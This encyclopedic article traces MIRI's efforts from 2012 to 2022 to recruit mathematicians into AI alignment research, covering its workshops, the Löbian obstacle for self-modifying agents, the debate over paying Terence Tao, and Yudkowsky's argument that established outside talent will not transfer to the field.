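# MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the recruitment of top mathematicians into AI alignment

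## Why MIRI wanted mathematicians, and whom it found (2012–2014)

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in early 2013. Its co-founder and best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is self-taught and never attended college, as Horgan noted in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

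MIRI works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their makers intend. It worries most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In its early years, the institute used "Friendly AI" to mean both a self-improving AI that keeps humane values and the research towards one.

MIRI long held that this research needed new mathematics and a few exceptionally able people to invent it. That belief was of practical use only if such people were willing to come and then did work relevant to alignment. MIRI first tested both conditions between 2012 and 2014, in a research programme it later abandoned.

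Little in the institute's first decade suggested that it would seek out mathematicians. Until 2004 it consisted of Yudkowsky alone, and from 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. In a 2009 advertisement, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the institute asked for capable people who aspired to rationality and cared about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). It listed dazzling brilliance at mathematics or philosophy only as a bonus, after management experience and social skills.

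### Turning philosophy into mathematics

By 2013 MIRI's priorities were very different. In explaining its strategy for that year, MIRI (2013) sorted the open questions about Friendly AI into "philosophy problems" and "math problems". Nobody could yet state the philosophy problems precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, while the math problems were precise enough for a mathematician to work on. MIRI hoped eventually to restate all the philosophy as mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done for information in 1948 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for rational choice in 1947.

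Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described another precedent in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013). Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others formalized the question mathematically and showed that one can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that makes such inferences in seconds.

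Muehlhauser also thought that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out. He cited Solomonoff induction, a formal recipe for learning from evidence, which some sophisticated thinkers had taken for a full solution to the problem of induction. In his view, it falls short for subtle reasons, and in a self-improving AI an omission like that could be fatal. If he was right, the dangerous step is turning the philosophy into mathematics, which happens before there is any theorem to prove, and mathematical ability alone doesn't guarantee doing it well.

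Still, mathematics was a practical choice because MIRI thought it could get other people to do it. Research on AI strategy rested on several contested assumptions, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the analysis clearly. Good philosophical work was also hard to buy. But a precisely stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, even one who thought MIRI's worries were nonsense. As evidence, MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog. His comment is good evidence that MIRI could get a great mathematician's attention, but weak evidence that it could get him to spend a month on its problems.

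### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's standard example of a math problem was the Löbian obstacle to self-modifying systems. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky announced a paper on it that he had written with Marcello Herreshoff, about 20,000 words long and aimed at mathematicians. "Tiling" agents are AI systems that approve the construction of successors much like themselves. Those successors approve further ones, so the same goals repeat like tiles on a floor.

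Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. T is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. The AI now considers building a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule and uses the same T. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 keeps the AI from approving the successor, even though the successor would be exactly as careful as the AI itself.

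Write T ⊢ φ when T proves the statement φ, and write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for those φ that T can prove anyway. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer. This is surprising, because anyone who relies on T presumably believes □φ → φ for every φ. But if T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove the falsehood 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

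The general proof takes four steps.

1. A standard construction yields a sentence L for which T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). Loosely, L reads "if T proves this sentence, then φ".
2. T can verify facts about its own proofs. It can show that a proof of L would give a proof of (□L → φ), and also that □L → □□L. Combining these, T ⊢ □L → □φ.
3. Now suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. With step 2, this gives T ⊢ □L → φ.
4. By step 1, (□L → φ) is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L. Since T can check that proof, T ⊢ □L as well, and step 3 then gives T ⊢ φ.

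Return to the AI and its successor. By reading the successor's code, the parent can establish, for any action b:

successor does b → □Safe(b)

Before it builds anything, it needs to know:

successor does b → Safe(b)

The parent still has to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves safe. The parent would therefore have to work out in advance whether each possible action is safe, and if it could do that, it would hardly need a cleverer successor.

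Giving the parent a stronger system helps only for a while. T+1 is T plus the axiom that T's proofs are sound. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a child that uses T, but the child is mathematically weaker than the parent, and its own child must be weaker still. A line that starts at T+100 can approve successors for only a hundred generations. The line still ends if it starts at an infinite level, because every descending sequence of ordinals (the numbers that index such levels) is finite.

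Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains ways round this, but they have drawbacks. In one, each system in an endless chain trusts the next under a condition that it can verify case by case but never in general. As a result, a system built on Peano arithmetic proves that standard set theory is inconsistent. Another, Benja Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", adds an unknown number k to the language. As long as k is above zero, the parent may accept what its successor proves, with k reduced by one. From outside the system, k can be as large as one likes, so the chain can run for any chosen number of generations. But nobody could say what k would mean as a belief of an actual machine.

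Work on the problem continued after the programme ended. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem. LaVictoire explained that the theorem captures the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the theorem to programs with limited computing resources. *Embedded Agency* (2019) places the tiling problem under "robust delegation", the question of how an agent can ensure that a far more intelligent successor still serves the agent's goals.

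How much the obstacle matters depends on how much an AI relies on strict proof. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to the reasoners in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which revise their estimates as they encounter new arguments. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the theorem by weakening belief so that an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. This blocks the counterpart of □L → □□L in step 2.

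### The plan of 2012

Problems like this one shaped MIRI's idea of whom it needed. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, called them "superhero mathematicians". They would probably have the ability of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, since the team would have to create a great deal of new mathematics. He also wanted them to be altruistic, because the fate of humanity might rest with the team, and trustworthy, because he expected most of the work to concern AI designs that would become more dangerous in the hands of people who worried less about safety. They had to be committed enough to reducing AI risk that no hedge fund could hire them away with dangerous knowledge. They also needed determination and unusual rationality. He wrote that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be "very close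 to 0".

MIRI would therefore have to make such people. Mathematical ability seemed to Muehlhauser the hardest of these qualities to change, so he put it first in a rough five-step funnel:

1. Find people with the required mathematical ability.
2. Train them in rationality and in the case for worrying about AI.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed.
4. Select from these the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined.
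5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

The bet was that conviction is easier to teach than mathematics.

Readers on LessWrong, where he published the plan, criticized its use of olympiads. One pointed out that the contest yields fewer than 500 candidates a year, misses everyone who never entered, and doesn't measure altruism or commitment. Defenders replied that "medal-winning level" described an ability and did not require a medal, and that contests give fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. Asked for a better predictor of raw ability, a reader proposed original research. The reply was that young people rarely have any to show, and that when they do, an adviser has often chosen the problem and guided the work. Another reader warned that recruits this young would need five to ten years before they could do basic research.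 A defender of the plan accepted the delay because MIRI could use the time to interest them in rationality and existential risk.

A more basic complaint was that the plan seemed to pair one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, with a team of mathematicians. The reader who raised it asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes, and wanted something closer to an even split between the two kinds of thinker. If MIRI could not find a second person with Yudkowsky's philosophical bent and enough skill, the reader thought it should not build the team at all.

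Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, gave three reasons for preferring young recruits: they are more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, they are not yet entrenched in careers and contests for status, and they are better at inventing new mathematics, because cognitive ability declines with age. He planned for MIRI to run SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for mathematically gifted high-school students, for roughly $30,000. MIRI would also send promising students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection, and with more money it would sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. It already had one of its best outreach tools in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, which had a surprising following in mathematics and computer science departments.

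One commenter asked whether Muehlhauser would turn away Edward Witten, the physicist and Fields medallist, then 60, if Witten called wanting to work on Friendly AI. The commenter feared a habit of mind that would shut out established people who came round to MIRI's view late, such as some future John Baez. Muehlhauser answered that he obviously would not turn Witten away, and that aiming at young people did not mean being closed to older ones.

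Baez was an apt choice. He was a mathematical physicist who had left his work on category theory and quantum gravity to look for something more useful to do, and he wrote in a comment on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* that talking to Yudkowsky had helped him decide what that should be. So mid-career mathematicians did sometimes change direction, and MIRI could influence one who did, but Baez became an interested reader rather than a Friendly AI researcher.

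Muehlhauser's claim about age was less certain than he made it sound. A commenter cited a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to under a quarter of the maximum. But the review also found that the average quality of a contribution does not change with age, and that exceptional researchers stay unusually productive. The same commenter remembered studies of more recent data in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive. This evidence doesn't affect Muehlhauser's other two reasons, but those are about who is easiest to persuade.

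While the institute still had its old name, Luke Muehlhauser asked strong mathematicians and contest winners what would persuade them to join. They mostly named earlier technical results and one or two cool people already on the team. Few cared about peer review. He thought they wanted proof that the problems were tractable and that this institute in particular could make progress on them, though he added that people often misjudge their own motives.

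### The workshops

MIRI lacked technical results, and it held workshops to produce them. A one-week experiment in November 2012 served as the model. In it, four researchers worked out the core of a probabilistic logic that gets around Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language cannot define its own truth. Five more workshops followed in 2013, and MIRI's *2013 in Review*, also by Muehlhauser, describes each.

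| Workshop | Length | Participants | Subject and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 3 weeks | 12, of whom 5 stayed throughout | As many open problems as possible; most progress on three, among them the Löbian obstacle |
| July 2013 | 1 week | 8 | Self-reflective agents, and reasoning about logical facts not yet worked out; less progress per day than in April |
| September 2013 | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory; new toy problems and some formal progress |
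| November 2013 (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | The July subjects again; results fed into December |
| December 2013 | 1 week | 13 | The same subjects; seven technical reports |

In all, 35 researchers took part, and seven more people came for a first day only. Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. Most of the rest were graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers.

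From June 2013 anyone could apply online. By the end of the year MIRI, which had one full-time researcher, had received 227 serious applications and assessed 180 of them. It judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop that year. MIRI had previously had little or no contact with about half of the 23.

MIRI expected to hire two of the participants in the first half of 2014. One participant, Nate Soares, had reached the required level in mathematics within the year by working through textbooks on MIRI's list of recommended courses. He came about as close as anyone to the kind of recruit the 2012 plan was meant to produce. By January 2015, Soares and Fallenstein were writing for the institute about "Vingean reflection", or how an agent can reason reliably about smarter successors (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

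Muehlhauser estimated that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous twelve years. But he added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those twelve years than MIRI and all its workshops made in 2013. Anyone who believed this would keep looking for a few extraordinary people.

### What MIRI learned

MIRI was selective throughout, but its 2012 recruiting plans had aimed at young people. The workshop participants were very bright, almost all under 30, and had published little. Muehlhauser concluded that the workshops needed more experienced people, who would know related results and formal tools, have a feel for productive research tactics, and be practised at writing for peer review. He wrote that he had already suspected most of the year's lessons and that events had confirmed them.

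The workshops also led to less independent work than he had hoped. The strategy for 2013 had assumed that a mathematician could help without caring about AI, and in one respect that was right. Nik Weaver, a mathematician who came for the first day of a workshop, took up the Löbian difficulty in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). One remedy he considers is to forbid the second agent to act at all, leaving it as an assistant that proves theorems. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The remedy is fine as logic, but it avoids much of the difficulty in the question of how an AI could safely hand over to a more capable successor.

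Muehlhauser described this kind of gap, without giving examples, in a conversation with the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that MIRI (2014) published. He said that people choose different pieces of a problem depending on whether they want to solve it for Friendly AI or for a mathematics journal, and that they can work on something that looks very close to what MIRI needs but is useless to it. He said that by far the most new progress had come from people who kept asking how an AI would use the result. He still thought a broad community could do much of the work without the Friendly AI label. The two views are compatible, but together they imply a smaller pool of useful contributors. If the useful contributors are those who share MIRI's purpose, a recruiter who finds talented mathematicians still has to persuade them to adopt that purpose.

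People already disagreed about whether mathematicians were the right people for the work. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) transcribes an October 2013 meeting between MIRI and several outside critics. Muehlhauser said that technical problems attracted more intelligent people than strategy did, and that he wanted "literally the smartest people in the world" to think about both. Steinhardt found this oversimplified. He said that people have different skills, and he was not sure that mathematicians had the best ones for the job.

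This stemmed from a disagreement about method. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether the complexity of a general AI was a reason to try harder for formal proofs or to move to statistical guarantees. Steinhardt leaned towards statistics, which would make logicians one kind of specialist among several. Yudkowsky doubted that statistical testing could give even 90 per cent confidence in a superintelligence, since it would operate in conditions that no test had sampled. He wanted something as dependable as theorem-proving at the core of self-modification, and he saw logicians as indispensable for that.

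Muehlhauser reported in the 2013 review that the top-notch researchers he hoped to work with most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to follow without more effort than they wanted to spend. MIRI had turned to mathematics partly because mathematicians can quickly pick up a precisely stated problem, but many of its problems were evidently not yet stated that precisely.

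Steinhardt thought that MIRI's differences from other researchers in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger problem than their unfamiliarity with its arguments, and he found much of Yudkowsky's writing neither clear nor concise. He also told Muehlhauser that academics work on what they can evaluate and avoid even important problems if the tools for them do not seem ready. He advised MIRI to show academics a well-defined next problem and to drop the large claims about superintelligence, since they could care about safety without accepting those claims. But he did not know how to convince AI researchers that decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, was relevant, because he doubted that it was. Muehlhauser doubted that the milder pitch would bring people to the problems Yudkowsky considered useful, and said he still had to find a way to get researchers to care about Friendly AI.

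## The proposal to pay Terence Tao $10 million (2021–2022)

In 2013 Muehlhauser could offer a mathematician little more than a week at a workshop and some interesting problems. By 2021 effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, had $46 billion to spend, by one estimate. AI risk was among its main causes, and some of MIRI's followers began to ask why nobody paid the best mathematician in the world to work on alignment.

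They usually meant Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who won the Fields Medal in 2006. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) called him perhaps the most respected living mathematician. Tao was 46 in late 2021, well past the age at which Muehlhauser had hoped to reach people, but some of his work was surprisingly close to MIRI's. He had been exploring whether a fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard laws of fluid motion, could in principle carry out computations. If it could, one might program a patch of fluid to rebuild itself as a smaller copy, over and over, until the flow broke down. One reader of LessWrong, the forum where Muehlhauser had published his recruiting plans, wondered whether Tao would enjoy applying such ideas to AI systems that build their own successors, but suspected that the resemblance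 was superficial.

### From a joke to a draft email

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) lists a version of the proposal from 2014. For years, people suggested it mostly as a joke. In November 2021, LessWrong published a transcript in which Yudkowsky discussed, very pessimistically, what anyone could still do about AI risk. A commenter recalled that "we used to joke about this" and asked whether anyone had considered actually paying Tao $10 million to work on the problem for a year. Another commenter asked whether anyone had considered just asking him.

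In March 2022 a second LessWrong post collected complaints about MIRI's hiring from readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. The post's author argued that if effective altruists had billions of dollars and too few qualified applicants, they should raise salaries until they had enough applicants. One of the blog's readers had proposed paying Tao $500,000 to work on alignment for six months a year, leaving the rest of his time for research on fluids. A researcher replied that people had already made that exact proposal several times.

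In June 2022, a LessWrong user who signs as P. posted a draft email to Tao and gave readers until 23 June to argue against sending it. P. had found no sign that anyone had already contacted Tao or people like him, and asked anyone who had to report how it went.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky had already replied to a LessWrong reader who asked what he thought about "unironically hiring Terry Tao". In the reply, which P. quoted, he wrote that MIRI would "absolutely pay him" if Tao came to them wanting to work on alignment. But he said that whenever he had raised such ideas, the advisers had all told him that money cannot get people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that "we" had already "extensively verified" that offering money doesn't particularly work for people such as university professors.

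The advisers were talking only about problems that don't interest the person, so their point wouldn't apply to Tao if alignment interested him. Yudkowsky didn't say whether anyone had asked Tao. One reader observed that Yudkowsky's words were consistent with Tao having declined, but also with people assuming he was uninterested because he had never got in touch. The reader thought this a poor assumption, since alignment and MIRI were too obscure to expect Tao to know of them and come forward. P. took the reply to mean that Yudkowsky had not even sent an email. Yudkowsky also didn't say how many professors the test had involved, or what anyone had offered them.

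### What money had bought elsewhere

One participant in the March 2022 discussion reported that people had offered a few leading researchers more than $500,000 a year. Most of these researchers worked in machine learning and computer science, where such offers are common, and those in universities often refused. A second participant had heard that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, once tried ordinary recruiting and failed, and vaguely remembered that MIRI had paid distinguished academics to engage with its ideas.

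These reports are second-hand and contain no counts, but they support Yudkowsky's point about professors. They are weaker evidence about Tao. A computer scientist who is still at a university has probably turned down industry money before, so one would expect a refusal. The participant who reported the refusals thought refusing might be less typical of mathematicians, and knew nothing specific about Tao.

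Some mathematicians do leave universities for better-paid work. A commenter on P.'s post mentioned Abhinav Kumar, who helped to solve how to pack spheres as densely as possible in 24 dimensions and then left an associate professorship at MIT for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. The commenter also noted that the Chinese technology company Huawei had recruited four Fields medallists. The commenter could not say what had motivated any one of them, but thought money had probably played a part for some.

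The Huawei case supports the proposal less than it seems to. According to Colbourn, all four medallists went on working in areas very close to their earlier research, whereas an alignment fellowship would require a change of subject. Kumar is a better precedent in that respect, but he joined a firm whose founder, Jim Simons, had in effect recruited a top mathematics department, so he would have had other mathematicians as colleagues.

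Supporters also cited John von Neumann, who occasionally did contract work for very large sums. A sceptic replied that von Neumann already worked across several sciences, so he was a poor guide to how someone who does only mathematics would respond to such an offer.

Colbourn argued that people who say they don't care about money are often thinking of personal consumption. A mathematician who doesn't want a yacht might still want to fund scholarships, prizes or an institute, and he wondered how many had ever turned down a very large offer with this in mind. The reported refusals don't answer that question, since they were of sums closer to $500,000 than $10 million. Colbourn acknowledged, however, that Tao had already won millions in prizes. A critic added that mathematicians who thought about money this way probably wouldn't be writing pure mathematics papers.

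Another commenter suspected that mathematicians want security more than wealth. The commenter argued that those who wanted wealth would already be in finance, whereas many would value a permanent post before 35. The commenter also pointed to France, which remains strong in mathematics although it pays its researchers badly. If so, an organisation could recruit many talented mathematicians with long contracts, but mostly younger ones. Such a contract would appeal less to Tao, who had had a secure job for decades.

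### A sabbatical for many

Some supporters therefore stopped insisting on Tao. One thought that $10 million would barely affect his decision, and suggested a sabbatical scheme open to all world-class mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Even the best people in theoretical fields can be short of funding, and many would eagerly accept a year's sabbatical without conditions. The commenter considered the lack of conditions crucial, but it would also leave recipients free to continue their old work, as Huawei's medallists did.

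Colbourn developed the idea into a detailed plan between November 2021 and November 2022. He suggested offering about $5 million for a year, by invitation, to Fields medallists or anyone leading alignment researchers would choose for a "dream team". Invitees, who could bring their families, would start with a two-week retreat, reading in the first week and talking to alignment researchers in the second. Those who became absorbed could then take a longer sabbatical. The recipient's university might also receive an endowment, so that UCLA would get $5 million alongside Tao's $10 million. Colbourn recognised that the scheme could backfire by drawing brilliant people into making AI more powerful instead of safer.

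P. guessed that the chance of convincing Tao was low, but that the chance of convincing at least one of 100 people like him might be decent. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of accepting, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. But the chances are independent only if people refuse for unrelated reasons. If most mathematicians refuse because alignment offers them no proper mathematical problem, asking 100 of them is not much better than asking five.

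### The cost of asking

Supporters thought the offer was worth trying because it would cost so little. Ten million dollars is 1/4,600 of $46 billion, and they believed that human survival might depend on solving alignment. One supporter thought that the best researchers might be more than a thousand times as productive as average ones. That figure is a guess, and people disputed whether mathematical talent would carry over to alignment at all, but the stakes were so large compared with the cost that supporters did not need much confidence in either.

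Critics worried more about trying Tao's patience than about the money. P.'s draft told him that alignment was very important and urgent, and that the leaders of two AI research organisations wanted him to work on it. One critic found it pushy, arguing that Tao had no reason to trust a stranger's judgement of what was urgent and might not consider the same people important as LessWrong readers did. The critic would have sent him technical arguments instead of the introductory course that P. recommended. Someone with a background in mathematics pointed out that Tao already ignores the cranks who fill the comments on his blog, telling him that he is wasting his time and should study their theories. An appeal based on emotion and anecdote, this commenter argued, would look much the same.

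Several readers also thought that each clumsy email would make Tao less willing to consider a better one later, and one linked this to the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, even if nearly everyone else thinks it unwise. If 500 readers each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to write to Tao, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99 per cent. P. had posted the draft partly to prevent this, and asked readers not to send their own emails without telling the others.

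The participant who had described the $500,000 refusals warned that some people react quite badly to offers of money, and that Tao might see one as a kind of bribe, which could permanently damage relations with him. The same participant thought a more tactful offer could probably avoid this.

Even if Tao were approached tactfully, he would need a problem to work on, and someone at MIRI told a member of the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety had no good, precisely stated mathematical questions ready for an outsider. That person thought money might alert a mathematician to the possibility of interesting questions but would probably not be enough to change the mathematician's focus. Researchers had made a similar complaint to MIRI in 2013, that its work was too informal, and the remedy was still to state the problems better. One commenter on P.'s post offered Tao a problem from the commenter's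 own work in random matrix theory, a subject on which Tao had written a book. The problem was to find what values a measure of similarity between two collections of matrices, ranging from 0 to 1, takes when the matrices are random. A mathematician could start on this at once, but its value for alignment depended on the commenter's own approach to making AI systems interpretable.

Most of the objections to the email were that it came from a stranger. Readers suggested that another professor should write, or that MIRI should find someone to introduce it. An introduction was possible, since the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant knew Tao slightly and had worked with other mathematicians at UCLA. One reader thought Maxim Kontsevich, another Fields medallist, was a better prospect because of what he had said on a 2014 panel with Tao. By the reader's account, Kontsevich was the only panellist who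 said that AI might match humans at mathematics within their lifetimes, and he added that working on it might be immoral.

### Why MIRI did not buy talent

A former MIRI recruiter replied in the March 2022 discussion, having joined in 2016 and been one of three people more or less responsible for recruiting. The former recruiter blamed MIRI's half-hearted hiring mainly on a lack of strong management. MIRI could not direct people closely, so it wanted people who could work out for themselves what would reduce the risk of human extinction. Someone who came for $1 million a year might instead turn MIRI into a place good at extracting money from donors. The former recruiter could imagine an organisation that knew how to use mercenaries, "but that org was not MIRI".

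MIRI was also short of skilled recruiters. Its most capable one, Buck Shlegeris, was also good at research, and the former recruiter estimated that about a year of Shlegeris's time yielded about a year's worth of work from the people he hired. For one post, MIRI proposed to pay someone to learn machine learning, but that person would then be qualified for a much better-paid job elsewhere. MIRI tried out more than one candidate, could not tell who would stay, and hired nobody. Promising people could also go unnoticed. In MIRI's early days, someone who knew the field well found valuable messages buried in Yudkowsky's inbox.

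Money came third on the former recruiter's list because it had arrived late. In 2016 MIRI asked employees how much they needed to stop worrying about money. A couple of years later it was paying engineers perhaps 60 per cent of what a large technology company would have offered. The former recruiter thought that by 2022 the field could reasonably "drop big piles of money" on anyone doing anything at all useful. Readers guessed that MIRI itself had anywhere from about $10 million, a figure based partly on its tax filings, to $10 billion. The lower guess is far more plausible, and if it is right, donors would have had to pay Tao's fee.

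This account concerns hiring in general and does not mention an approach to Tao, but it adds a reason that Yudkowsky did not give in his reply. Even if $10 million had persuaded Tao to come, MIRI would have had trouble managing anyone who was there mainly for the money. Muehlhauser had wanted people so committed that no hedge fund could tempt them away, and ten years later MIRI was still relying on commitment instead of management.

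MIRI also expected job applicants to show commitment first. Its advertisement for research fellows listed steps to take before applying: attend a research workshop and several local meetings, and post original ideas online. One critic found that the latest workshop on MIRI's list dated from 2018 and that the meeting nearest to Tao's office was six hours away by car. Given Yudkowsky's promise, Tao could presumably have skipped these steps, but only after deciding that he wanted the job.

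### Who spoke to Tao

One person, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, is on record as having raised the subject with Tao. He said on the company's podcast in March 2022 that as AI approached human level, developers might do best to stop improving its performance for a while and analyse it in minute detail, perhaps even prove things about it mathematically. He imagined assembling the world's best scientists for this, like the Avengers, and said he had told Tao it was more pressing than the greatest problems in mathematics. But he also said, "I didn't quite tell him the full plan of that". Hassabis was describing a future emergency, and he did not report an offer or Tao's response. P. drafted a second email to ask Hassabis why he was waiting, since rival companies would not stop when DeepMind did.

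P. seems never to have sent the email to Tao. According to an edit to the post, someone with a much better chance of success would be contacting Tao soon. When a reader later asked for news, nobody had reported a result, so there is no record of whether that person wrote to Tao or how he answered.

Colbourn was about to publish his fellowship plan in November 2022 when FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a proposal to spend millions on salaries now looked inappropriate. Colbourn finally published the plan in March 2023, but by then he considered a worldwide halt to the development of human-level AI more urgent. He had privately asked many people and organisations to take on the plan, but none was keen enough to try even the two-week retreat, the cheapest available test of whether top mathematicians would come.

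Tao did become involved with AI, at first through mathematics. XTX Markets' *AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members* (2024) reports that in February 2024 he joined a committee advising on a prize for AI that can do olympiad mathematics. Marcus writes that Tao was optimistic that autumn about a future shared by humans and machines, but had radically changed his mind by September 2026. That month Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists. The signatories object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians value them for the understanding that comes from solving them. Despite its title, the declaration is mainly about the future of mathematics and other intellectual work, and hardly discusses how to control systems more capable than people.

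Five days later Tao came closer to MIRI's concern. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), a post on Tao's blog, announced that 42 mathematicians had written to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026) reported that they asked the president to declare an AI "emergency". Tao added a note to the post saying that he supports the letter but was not eligible to sign it because he has collaborated with the AI industry. Green argued that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is advancing, perhaps better than other scientists can. In 2022 P. had no such evidence to offer Tao and had to appeal to the opinions of Hassabis and Yudkowsky instead.

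## Yudkowsky's argument that outside talent will not transfer (2022)

In June 2022, the month of P.'s draft email to Tao, Yudkowsky argued that nobody should expect great alignment work from paying "$5 million apiece" to "legible geniuses" who had made their names in other subjects. A legible genius is someone with achievements that outsiders can easily verify, such as the proof of a famous conjecture. The argument implies that an email like P.'s would be pointless even if Tao said yes. It is item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He did not mention Tao or mathematics, but at least one reader thought he was answering proposals to recruit mathematicians.

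Much of the list is about why alignment differs from ordinary research. Scientists usually learn from failure, but if the first AI able to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to try again. Yudkowsky did not think the problem impossible, and expected that people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. His argument about geniuses has four steps:

1. Legible geniuses come from fields with tight feedback loops, where researchers soon learn whether a result is right. They might not do equally great work without that signal.
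2. They chose a field where others could recognise their talent, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere.
3. The ability that alignment needs is rare, so any particular genius probably lacks it.
4. Newcomers can't tell good alignment work from bad. Neither can the people paying them, unless Yudkowsky checks everything himself, and he said he lacked the stamina for that.

He conceded that very talented people are more likely than a random person to make core contributions, especially if they are still in their twenties, genuinely interested and well read in the subject. These are roughly the recruits Muehlhauser wanted in 2012. In item 43, Yudkowsky imagined a world that survives, where half the people going into string theory had gone into alignment instead and made real progress. So he thought talent for mathematical physics could carry over to alignment, and his doubts were about people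 who had already established themselves in other fields.

### Feedback in mathematics and in alignment

A LessWrong reader asked which fields lack tight feedback loops, since a recruiter might look there instead, and suggested computer security. Another replied that the impressive branches of security, such as finding unknown flaws in software, impress people because they have very tight loops. This second reader added that the few people who are exceptionally good at defending large companies are known only to a small circle of specialists, and doubted that MIRI could identify them. A recruiter who avoids legible geniuses is therefore left with candidates who are much harder to find.

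Only some work in mathematics gets quick feedback. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but may need years to find out whether a new theory was worth building. For this reason, one forum user thought Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, was a better choice than Tao. Scholze had made his career by giving structure to areas of mathematics that had no settled framework, and alignment is in roughly the same state. The same user was confident that Scholze was too busy with mathematics to switch.

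Alignment may also offer more feedback than Yudkowsky allowed. One forum user pointed out that researchers can propose a scheme, try to break it, and work out what else the same attack would break. This user thought the main problem was a lack of concepts rather than poor feedback, just as Euclid lacked the concepts to do algebraic topology.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research group, replied to the whole list later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepted that the highest-level questions would depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning. Companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it in time. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments before the critical attempt, and he pointed to toy models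 of alignment failure and to unanswered theoretical questions. If he is right, a mathematician would get useful feedback on many parts of the problem and would lack it mainly when choosing which part to work on.

### Does mathematical ability carry over?

Yudkowsky's point about choosing a legible field is weak when applied to older mathematicians. MIRI began only in 2000, when Tao was in his mid-twenties, so people his age or older could hardly have chosen alignment research when they picked their subject.

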